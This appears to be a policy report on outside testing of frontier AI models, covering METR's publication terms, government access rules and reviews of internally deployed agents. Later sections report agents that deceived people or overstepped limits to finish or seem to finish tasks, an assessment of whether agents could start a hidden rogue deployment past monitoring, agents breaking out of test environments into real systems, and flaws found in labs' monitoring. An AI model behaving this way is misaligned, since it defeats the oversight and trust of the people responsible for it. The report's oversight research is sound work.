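OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers may publish without approval after a release if they run their tests independently on the released model. This lets them report on anything the product will do for a customer, but not on abilities that its safeguards hide. According to the institute, Anthropic and xAI let testers publish after a company review and possible redaction, and Z.ai requires no approval once the model is out.

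### METR's terms from 2023 to 2026

METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements. The post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that nobody should describe the work as an audit. However, METR published a paper on GPT-4 agents in 2023, presumably with OpenAI's consent.

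By 2025 METR was regularly publishing under its own name, after company review. In October Anthropic checked METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and made no changes. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released the review alongside their own report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its questionnaire, but it could describe a problem with one of them. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

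Anthropic had a general veto over METR's next two reviews. The second, in May 2026, was a good test of how Anthropic would use it, because the review criticized Anthropic's evidence. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and had reported that none of them thought Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. METR revealed that one of them had never directly answered the question. The lowest probability the others could choose was "<50%", which could still mean they saw a substantial chance that the model met the threshold.

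Anthropic let METR publish all of this without redactions. A veto would also have been hard to hide, because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the report.

| Date | METR's publication | Company's control | Changes METR reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 evaluation | OpenAI's approval | Cut long reasoning extracts, details of OpenAI's assurances and context about an interim report |
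| October 2025 | Review of Anthropic's pilot risk report | Anthropic's review | None |
| March 2026 | Review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Redaction and a general veto | Reworded one minor criticism |
| May 2026 | Review of Anthropic's section on automated research | Redaction and a general veto | None |
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | Redaction of non-public facts, no veto | Cut some supporting details |
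| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | OpenAI's approval | None to conclusions or tone |

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had much more freedom in publishing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR wrote a private report for each company, got that company's approval for any non-public information METR wanted to disclose, and then wrote the public report itself. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

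The companies still had considerable control, because each could leave the pilot silently and for any reason until it approved the release of its non-public information. Readers can't tell whether another company started the process and dropped out. If a company with alarming results had dropped out, the report would have made the industry look safer than it was.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where. Readers have METR's word that its conclusions don't depend on the missing material, but they can't check all the evidence behind them. (METR made a similar statement about OpenAI's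 redactions in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces.)

METR admits that its need for good working relationships with companies affected its judgment. This was one reason it offered the silent exit, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

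Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing. But a tester who needs a company's cooperation next year may demand stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, and readers couldn't tell. The lack of comparisons is also a drawback, because a regulator or customer would want to know which company had the weakest controls. METR stands by its conclusions, but it doesn't present the pilot as a robust form of accountability, and it wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards.

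OpenAI did not extend the pilot's terms to its next model launch, and a month later METR again needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The pilot covered four companies and was not tied to a launch, whereas the Sol evaluation concerned one company's new product. This probably explains the difference in terms better than security does, since the known changes to OpenAI's security came in 2025 and August 2026.

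METR's publication rights have widened overall since 2023, while the companies tightened security. METR has also kept publishing since August 2026. METR's *Updates* lists a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two further reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting, and an October account of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The list does not include the terms of these projects, so companies could have narrowed METR's rights without METR publishing less.

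### What companies removed

Few people would object if a company removed details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Removing trade secrets is more contentious, because readers may need those facts to judge a safety claim. If a company removed findings because they were embarrassing, the public would lose much of the value of an outside test.

The clearest evidence on the reasons for redactions concerns Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one, but showed all five to METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) largely accepted these reasons, but found that one of the four "intellectual property" passages contained only commercially sensitive information. METR thought the public safety redaction also protected Anthropic's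 operational security. It agreed that publishing the passages would not have greatly improved public understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

Four of the five redactions were for commercial reasons. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for removing details of its training methods, data filtering and internal research. METR agreed that these details would plausibly help competitors. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the removed details about differences between models, and Anthropic added some of this information to the final version.

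Anthropic required only one change to METR's own text in March 2026, and it also protected a trade secret. METR had to be vaguer about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training. Sato did not give a reason for each of OpenAI's redactions to the GPT-5 report. A commercial motive is plausible for redacting the reasoning extracts, but less obvious for redacting the details of OpenAI's assurances.

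METR has not reported any case of a company removing a finding because it was unflattering. This is only moderately reassuring, because METR depends on the companies for access and a confidentiality agreement could make such a removal hard to describe. The criticism METR did publish is stronger evidence. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems. METR published this and added that it now had slightly more reason to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

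Criticism can also disappear during drafting without anyone censoring it. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems and answered other objections privately. This improved Anthropic's report. METR gave both sets of totals in a footnote but did not list the criticisms it had dropped.

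METR handled this better in 2026. Its March review lists two significant and six minor issues that METR dropped after Anthropic revised its report. In May, METR published two versions of its review. One assessed the report as it stood. The other, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), took account of the corrections METR expected. METR recommended that readers use the original.

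### Independent reports and system cards

Apollo has published its own reports on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, SecureBio on GPT-5.5, and Irregular on GPT-5. UK AISI has published results for Claude Mythos Preview and the Astra models. Testers' work can also reach the public through a developer. Apollo and Anthropic issued a joint statement on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's system card describes the week CAISI spent testing that model.

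OpenAI has the final say over its system cards. It either summarizes a tester's findings or agrees on excerpts with the tester, who can check the facts before release. This check should catch false statements, but it gives the tester little power over what OpenAI leaves out. A summary could accurately report a low rate of bad behavior and omit the tester's doubts about whether the test was realistic. If the tester has also published a full report, readers can compare it with the system card.

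Google DeepMind's testers were even less visible for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose their own methods but gave their analyses and raw data to the company, whose staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. xAI's testers had a right to publish, but xAI did not name them either, so it is hard to find out whether any did.

Nobody outside these arrangements can count the results that stay private. When METR works with unreleased models, it keeps even the developer's identity secret internally, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), so a test that neither side announces may leave no public trace. Confidentiality can also limit what testers tell each other. For the 2025 review, METR received permission to talk to Apollo about its tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.

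### Payment and independence

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results, and Apollo Research does not accept work on such terms. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being evaluated.

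These rules prevent a company from buying a particular result, but testers still have an incentive to please the company so that it hires them again. That incentive is probably stronger for a tester with only a few possible customers.

METR avoids this by relying mostly on donations, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to refuse company money. But it uses significant amounts of free model access from the companies, both for evaluations and for its general research and engineering. If a company withdrew that access, METR would lose support for its other work as well as the chance to test the company's next model.

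### The case for company review

OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications to protect confidential information and check facts. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that detailed information about safeguards could help people get around them. Testers can misunderstand an unfamiliar model, and the company may be able to explain its behavior. METR, for instance, withdrew a criticism of Anthropic's evidence on refusals after Anthropic gave it a private explanation.

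METR accepts much of this case. It sees value in companies being able to share technical details with outsiders without those details spreading further. If testers could publish anything they saw, companies would probably show them less.

But companies don't need a veto over the whole report to correct mistakes or protect secrets. In the Frontier Risk Report, they could do the first through the courtesy draft and the second through redactions. METR wants future reviews of its work to be limited to redactions, and its agreements with Anthropic already let it tell readers when something has been redacted. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff also contributed to AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations, which covers independence and transparency.

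Even when a company can only redact a tester's findings, the burden of proof can fall on the tester. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had just run a months-long process to inform the public about loss-of-control risk complains that evaluators must justify in advance each piece of information they want to share. The author argues that complete transparency about research would make AI alignment far easier to govern. But companies are unlikely to give up their trade secrets voluntarily, and some of that research could help people misuse models. A more modest change would be to let testers publish by default and require the company to justify each redaction.

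## What governments and regulators were given

For most of the period since 2023, government testers had no more right to see a model than METR or Apollo did. UK AISI and CAISI tested unreleased models because the companies agreed. In August 2026, the European Commission gained legal powers to examine models. Three American states have passed laws that mainly require companies to publish documents and report incidents.

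### The testing promise at Bletchley Park

On November 2, 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies had agreed to test new models before release. It was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, according to UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023).

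The written outcome, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), promised less than the speech did. Leaders of governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, recognised the importance of working together on tests. Governments accepted an increasing role in making sure outside evaluations happen before and after deployment. But no company committed to handing over a model, and the statement doesn't specify a testing period or level of access.

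The statement also left unclear which government should do the testing. It gave governments this role for models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments. Since most frontier developers are American, a company could read this as leaving the tests to the US government. Under the same passage, governments also remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed in their countries.

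### Politico's report and the companies' reasons

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the tests were not happening. According to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that summarised the story in its newsletter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give UK AISI their models before release. Only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it.

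Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Sources at the labs also said testing could leak intellectual property or delay releases. None of these reasons concerned theft of weights. The fear of leaks comes closest, but it is mainly commercial, and Google DeepMind had granted access despite having similar secrets to protect.

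The Center for AI Safety concluded that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Some readers objected that nobody had produced a written commitment, and the Center revised its article to describe the evidence more clearly. The objection is fair because the companies broke no published promise, but their quoted replies to Politico did not dispute that there had been an agreement.

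When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said the UK AI Safety Institute had tested the model before release and shared the results with its US counterpart.

### The US agreements and joint tests of 2024

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. It was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as it still was in 2025. Both memoranda provide for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The announcement gave no number of days for this access and did not mention versions with fewer safeguards. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

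The agreements soon led to joint tests with UK AISI. The two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. They published a report on each, with scores and comparisons to earlier models. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model. In most of its attempts to bypass Claude's built-in safeguards, the American institute got answers the model should have refused. In both reports, the institutes warned that they had limited time and resources.

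These were the kind of tests Sunak had described a year earlier. The American agreements may have helped by answering objections like Meta's, since American companies were now dealing with their own government. But the agreements can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had given UK AISI a model two months before signing one.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind was ahead of its rivals on government testing in early 2024. A year later, it was the subject of the best-documented dispute about such testing.

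At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its usual document on safety tests. On April 3, the head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a card when the model went into full production. But by then Google had rolled the model out to all its free users, TIME reported.

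*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, records that on April 9 Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether UK AISI had been involved. The first model card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. An update on April 28 mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any.

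In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its pledge. A spokesperson replied that "as part of our development process" the company's models undergo safety checks by UK AISI and others, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the same reply. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March 25 release, although a reader would naturally take the reply to mean that UK AISI had tested the model before the public could use it. Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

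The Seoul pledge didn't require Google to give UK AISI the model early, so the late access didn't itself break it. Google's five months of silence about who had tested the model is harder to defend, because the pledge specifically covered that information. Google could argue that an experimental version didn't count as a release, and that UK AISI had the model before the final version came out in June. The signatories wanted to rule out this argument by defining deployment as the moment the public can use a model. They also asked Google to name its testers and publish exact testing dates.

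Google did not cite security as a reason for the late access or for withholding UK AISI's name. Its stated reason for the missing report concerned product labelling. Hersey (2025) reports in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing institutes by September 2025.

### The US executive order and accord of 2026

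President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It directs the government to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The defense, treasury, homeland security and commerce departments are all involved.

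The government can then have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, who get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

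The American maximum of 30 calendar days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so it is close to the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. But the EU figure is a minimum, while a company could give the American government three days and still comply with the order.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the order also doesn't require companies to share information about their latest models. Companies may still find it hard to refuse. That June, the government cleared GPT-5.6 Sol for public rollout, which sounds more like an approval process than an offer of help with testing.

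The order that covers government access also has the stated aim of protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026). The administration evidently thought that early access for its own agencies was compatible with tighter security.

As of September 10, the White House had not published its August framework for these tests, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until it does, outsiders cannot see what companies agreed to provide or what happens if a model does alarmingly well at hacking.

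On September 29, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. They include internal and external audits and oversight by company boards, and the White House was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) more critically summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". An external audit could give outsiders extensive access to a company, but a company that chooses its own auditor and the scope of the audit could also limit that access.

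By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News about concerns for the center's independence. A tester that answers to the White House may have more influence over companies, but it may also find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the administration or a company it favours.

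### What government testers can add

Government testers can use secret information. AISI explained in October 2024 that working out how a model could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive details about methods and the people who might use them. Private testers can measure whether a model answers questions about a dangerous pathogen, but government testers may also know which step actual terrorists have failed at and can check whether the model helps with it.

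Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because most private testers cannot lawfully hold the information needed to judge a model's answers. Anthropic wrote in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had begun assessing its models in April 2024. Concern about nuclear security thus led the company to give outsiders more access. The company and the agency later built a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

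Government security experts also helped UK AISI build its systems. This should make developers less worried that a tester will leak their secrets, though it doesn't address their fear of a delayed launch.

State testers need time like anyone else. In 2024 UK AISI was piloting three tiers of testing:

- **Light:** automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
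- **Standard:** tests by hand and new attack strategies, which take one to two weeks.
- **Elevated:** full attacks by experts and sometimes trials with human participants, which can take several weeks.

Worrying results at one tier were supposed to trigger the next. UK AISI had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6, so it could hardly have gone beyond the first tier in most areas. It prepares for short windows by writing and approving its experiments, and even draft reports, before a model arrives. That saves time on planned tests, but it still doesn't leave weeks for follow-up when a model does something unexpected.

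### Whether a security focus brought more access and less publicity

UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the British government stressed at the time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that the focus had been on security from the start, but the institute had also worked on social effects, such as the manipulation of public opinion.

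Renaming UK AISI doesn't seem to have brought it better access. It had tested several unreleased models before the change, and six weeks after the change Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving it early access. UK AISI also kept publishing, and its December 2026 report on the Astra models includes detailed results on one of the most sensitive subjects it studies.

In the United States, government access to models seems to have come with less public disclosure. The 2024 memoranda covered safety risks in general, and the institute published its joint results with UK AISI. The 2026 order offers the government up to 30 days with a model, but its tests of hacking ability are classified, and the White House did not publish the framework for at least its first month. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since companies could train models to pass a published test and attackers could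 use detailed results to choose a model. Neither is a good reason to hide how many days testers had or whether they received a version without safeguards.

Secrecy can also keep information from the developer. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it did not want to reveal its full testing methods and was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might bear on national security. A developer might therefore learn that its model has a dangerous ability without learning enough to fix it.

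### Which governments received Mythos and Astra

Early access has differed by country as well as by company. The table covers the clearest cases.

| Model and release | Government tester | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, March 2024 | UK AISI | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | UK AISI | Yes |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | UK AISI and the US institute | Yes |
| o1, December 2024 | UK AISI and the US institute | Yes |
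| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | UK AISI | No, only afterwards |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI and CAISI | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Apparently, since OpenAI's system card describes its work |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No |

Claude Mythos Preview is hard to place in the table because Anthropic at first offered it, in April 2026, only to selected organisations. The British government had access that month through UK AISI, while most companies and researchers did not.

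OpenAI's system card for Astra identifies UK AISI as a government tester, but it is less clear what CAISI received. It is also unclear whether the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, or any national authority in the EU had early access to Mythos Preview or Astra. The Commission had to write to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 for details of their agents' break-ins that summer, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. This suggests the Commission relied on the companies' accounts, at least for these incidents.

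Britain's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. The Trump administration asked developers to withhold unreleased models from UK AISI, then later reversed the request. If the request was in force when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it could explain why the institute did not get access to the model before its release. The actual reason has not been disclosed.

The UK has little legal leverage in such cases. Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share safety tests. TIME wrote that by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to align more closely with the Trump administration.

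### Rights to access and duties to disclose

Few of the rules now in place give outsiders a right to examine a model.

| Rule | Access for outsiders | Disclosure by the company |
|---|---|---|
| US memoranda, 2024 | Before and after release, not legally binding | None announced |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Up to 30 days for the US government, voluntary | None compelled |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand access | Documents and serious incidents, to the authorities |
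| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must involve outside evaluators, with exceptions | Safety report to the AI Office by the time of release |
| California SB 53 | None required | Safety framework, test summaries and incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | None required | Safety framework and incidents |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 | Similar to California and New York |

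#### The European Union

The Code of Practice has the most detailed terms for outside evaluators. Signatories can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the terms for evaluators, and Meta declined to sign.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They must give the evaluators adequate time (usually at least 20 business days), information and access. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internals, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also may not store or analyse the evaluators' queries without permission, which is close to what UK AISI asked for in 2024.

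The two main exceptions let a company skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must take the missing evaluation into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company that set very demanding qualifications might find that nobody met them.

Evaluators need suitable information security to qualify and must agree to protect confidential information. A company must also consider how access could endanger the model and put suitable protections in place. A signatory that feared theft could therefore insist on a controlled interface or a supervised room. Because security is not a separate exception, it would find it harder to justify giving no access at all, though words like "adequate" and "appropriate" leave much open to dispute.

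Signatories give the AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the EU market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. This exception could matter more as the United States classifies its own tests, because an American company might be unable to tell the AI Office what those tests found.

The Commission's own powers go further than the Code and include the clearest legal right to access in any of the rules compared here. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

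The first use of these powers may concern the AI agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

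Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers have contested whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions". The agents reached real companies' systems, but their developers had not planned a real-world test, so that wording may not settle whether the exemption applies.

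The outcome will affect access as well as fines. If the exemption covers everything a company does before launch, the Commission's right to examine a model may begin only once it is on sale. European officials would then have strong powers over released products, but access before release would still depend on the Code and the companies' cooperation.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, including how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used none could comply by saying so. This requirement would at least prevent a repeat of Google's silence over Gemini 2.5 Pro, if the summary were specific enough.

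The law lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore tell commercial redactions from security ones if the company describes them honestly.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is small for companies of this size, so publicity may do more to make them comply.

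Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check a company's internal records and question its staff, which few outside testers have been able to do. But companies release several models a year, so auditors may often find out whether a company kept its promises about testing only after the models have gone on sale.

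## Outside testing of models used inside labs

AI companies use new models in their own work before they sell them, a practice called internal deployment. Employees may have a model write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Most outside tests happen shortly before a launch, after some of this work is done. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that testers have mostly used external interfaces, although many of the risks depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally.

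### Why tests before a launch come too late

A tester who gets a model a week before launch can still help the company fix the product, but can't undo anything the model did while employees were using it. An agent with an employee's permissions could damage systems or tamper with research long before any customer sees it. Such an agent may also have fewer safeguards than the product, a possibility that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises but calls speculative because outsiders know so little about internal systems.

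*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company using its best model internally to speed up research can also change what it releases and how soon. When a released product misbehaves, users notice and the company often responds. The paper argues that internal deployment removes this check entirely, which is slightly too strong. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR could learn only what OpenAI had noticed and chose to share.

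Companies rarely publish when employees started using a model, so outsiders can usually work out only a minimum gap. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the minimum was 13 days, counting from METR's published evaluation, by which time OpenAI had already used the model internally. For GPT-6 Astra, it was 27 days, counting from the day OpenAI paused some internal work with the model. The true gaps may be much longer, though some of the early work was presumably development and testing.

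Outside reviews of internal models can also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the models Anthropic had on July 15, but METR published it 16 weeks later, on November 5. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low. It also thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July 15.

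California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice already require developers to send regulators certain non-public reports about internal use of their models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The paper proposes that developers report what their internal models can do, how employees use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. Some rules exempt research, but the distinction between research and deployment is unclear, since a model that writes code for its successor could count as either.

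### METR's pilot at four companies

In late 2025 METR set out to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) traces the idea to its evaluation of GPT-5 that summer. The first attempt ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and led to the *Frontier Risk Report*.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw reasoning traces. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR combined this information with its own tests of public models and published evidence such as system cards.

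METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess the agents' capabilities, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the example of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. They did best when progress was easy to check, and worse when they needed strategic judgment, stealth or a good understanding of an opponent.

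To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. It rated how far each agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much the agent had tried to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehavior, so this finding depends mostly on what agents did during real work and difficult tests.

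Opportunity depended largely on monitoring. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many cases of harmful behavior. The most advanced models also needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something useful to read. METR based this finding about reasoning partly on information about the models' architecture, which made long chains of unwritten reasoning impossible. It also measured how well models did on four benchmarks when they couldn't reason in writing first.

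METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were constrained by their limited abilities, since METR did not find that they lacked motive or opportunity. METR expected those limits to weaken substantially within months.

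### What METR could not check

METR depended on each company to identify its most capable model and describe the model's architecture. It also relied on statements that the companies had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If one of these statements was wrong, the company's monitors could be less reliable than METR thought.

The collection of incidents has a similar weakness. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, and they may not report all of those. METR treated a lack of evidence as informative in some cases, but a lack of reported incidents is less reassuring when monitoring is uneven.

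The pilot covered only four companies, any of which could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR says its evidence was still broad enough to put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. This is an improvement on testing one model before launch, but the limit applied to agents in use in February and March, and the report came out on May 19, nine weeks after the assessment ended.

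### Placements inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Around the time of the pilot, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's agent monitoring. The tester had access to internal systems and could question staff. An Anthropic employee had started the project separately from the pilot. METR published an account of the work on March 26, 2026 and used the findings in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

OpenAI hosted a similar exercise in July and August 2026. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They intended the exercise as a pilot for giving outside researchers deep access to a company's systems, according to *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. METR published its account on October 22.

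Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and the companies have since fixed at least some of them. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this claim and would presumably need access again to do so.

The researchers could try out the monitoring systems themselves, which nobody can do from a company's written description. By contrast, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers working this way are unlikely to find a fault that the company doesn't know about.

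### The second round and employee-like access

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. On December 5, its home page featured no second report of that kind, but did feature a new assessment of one of the four companies, Anthropic.

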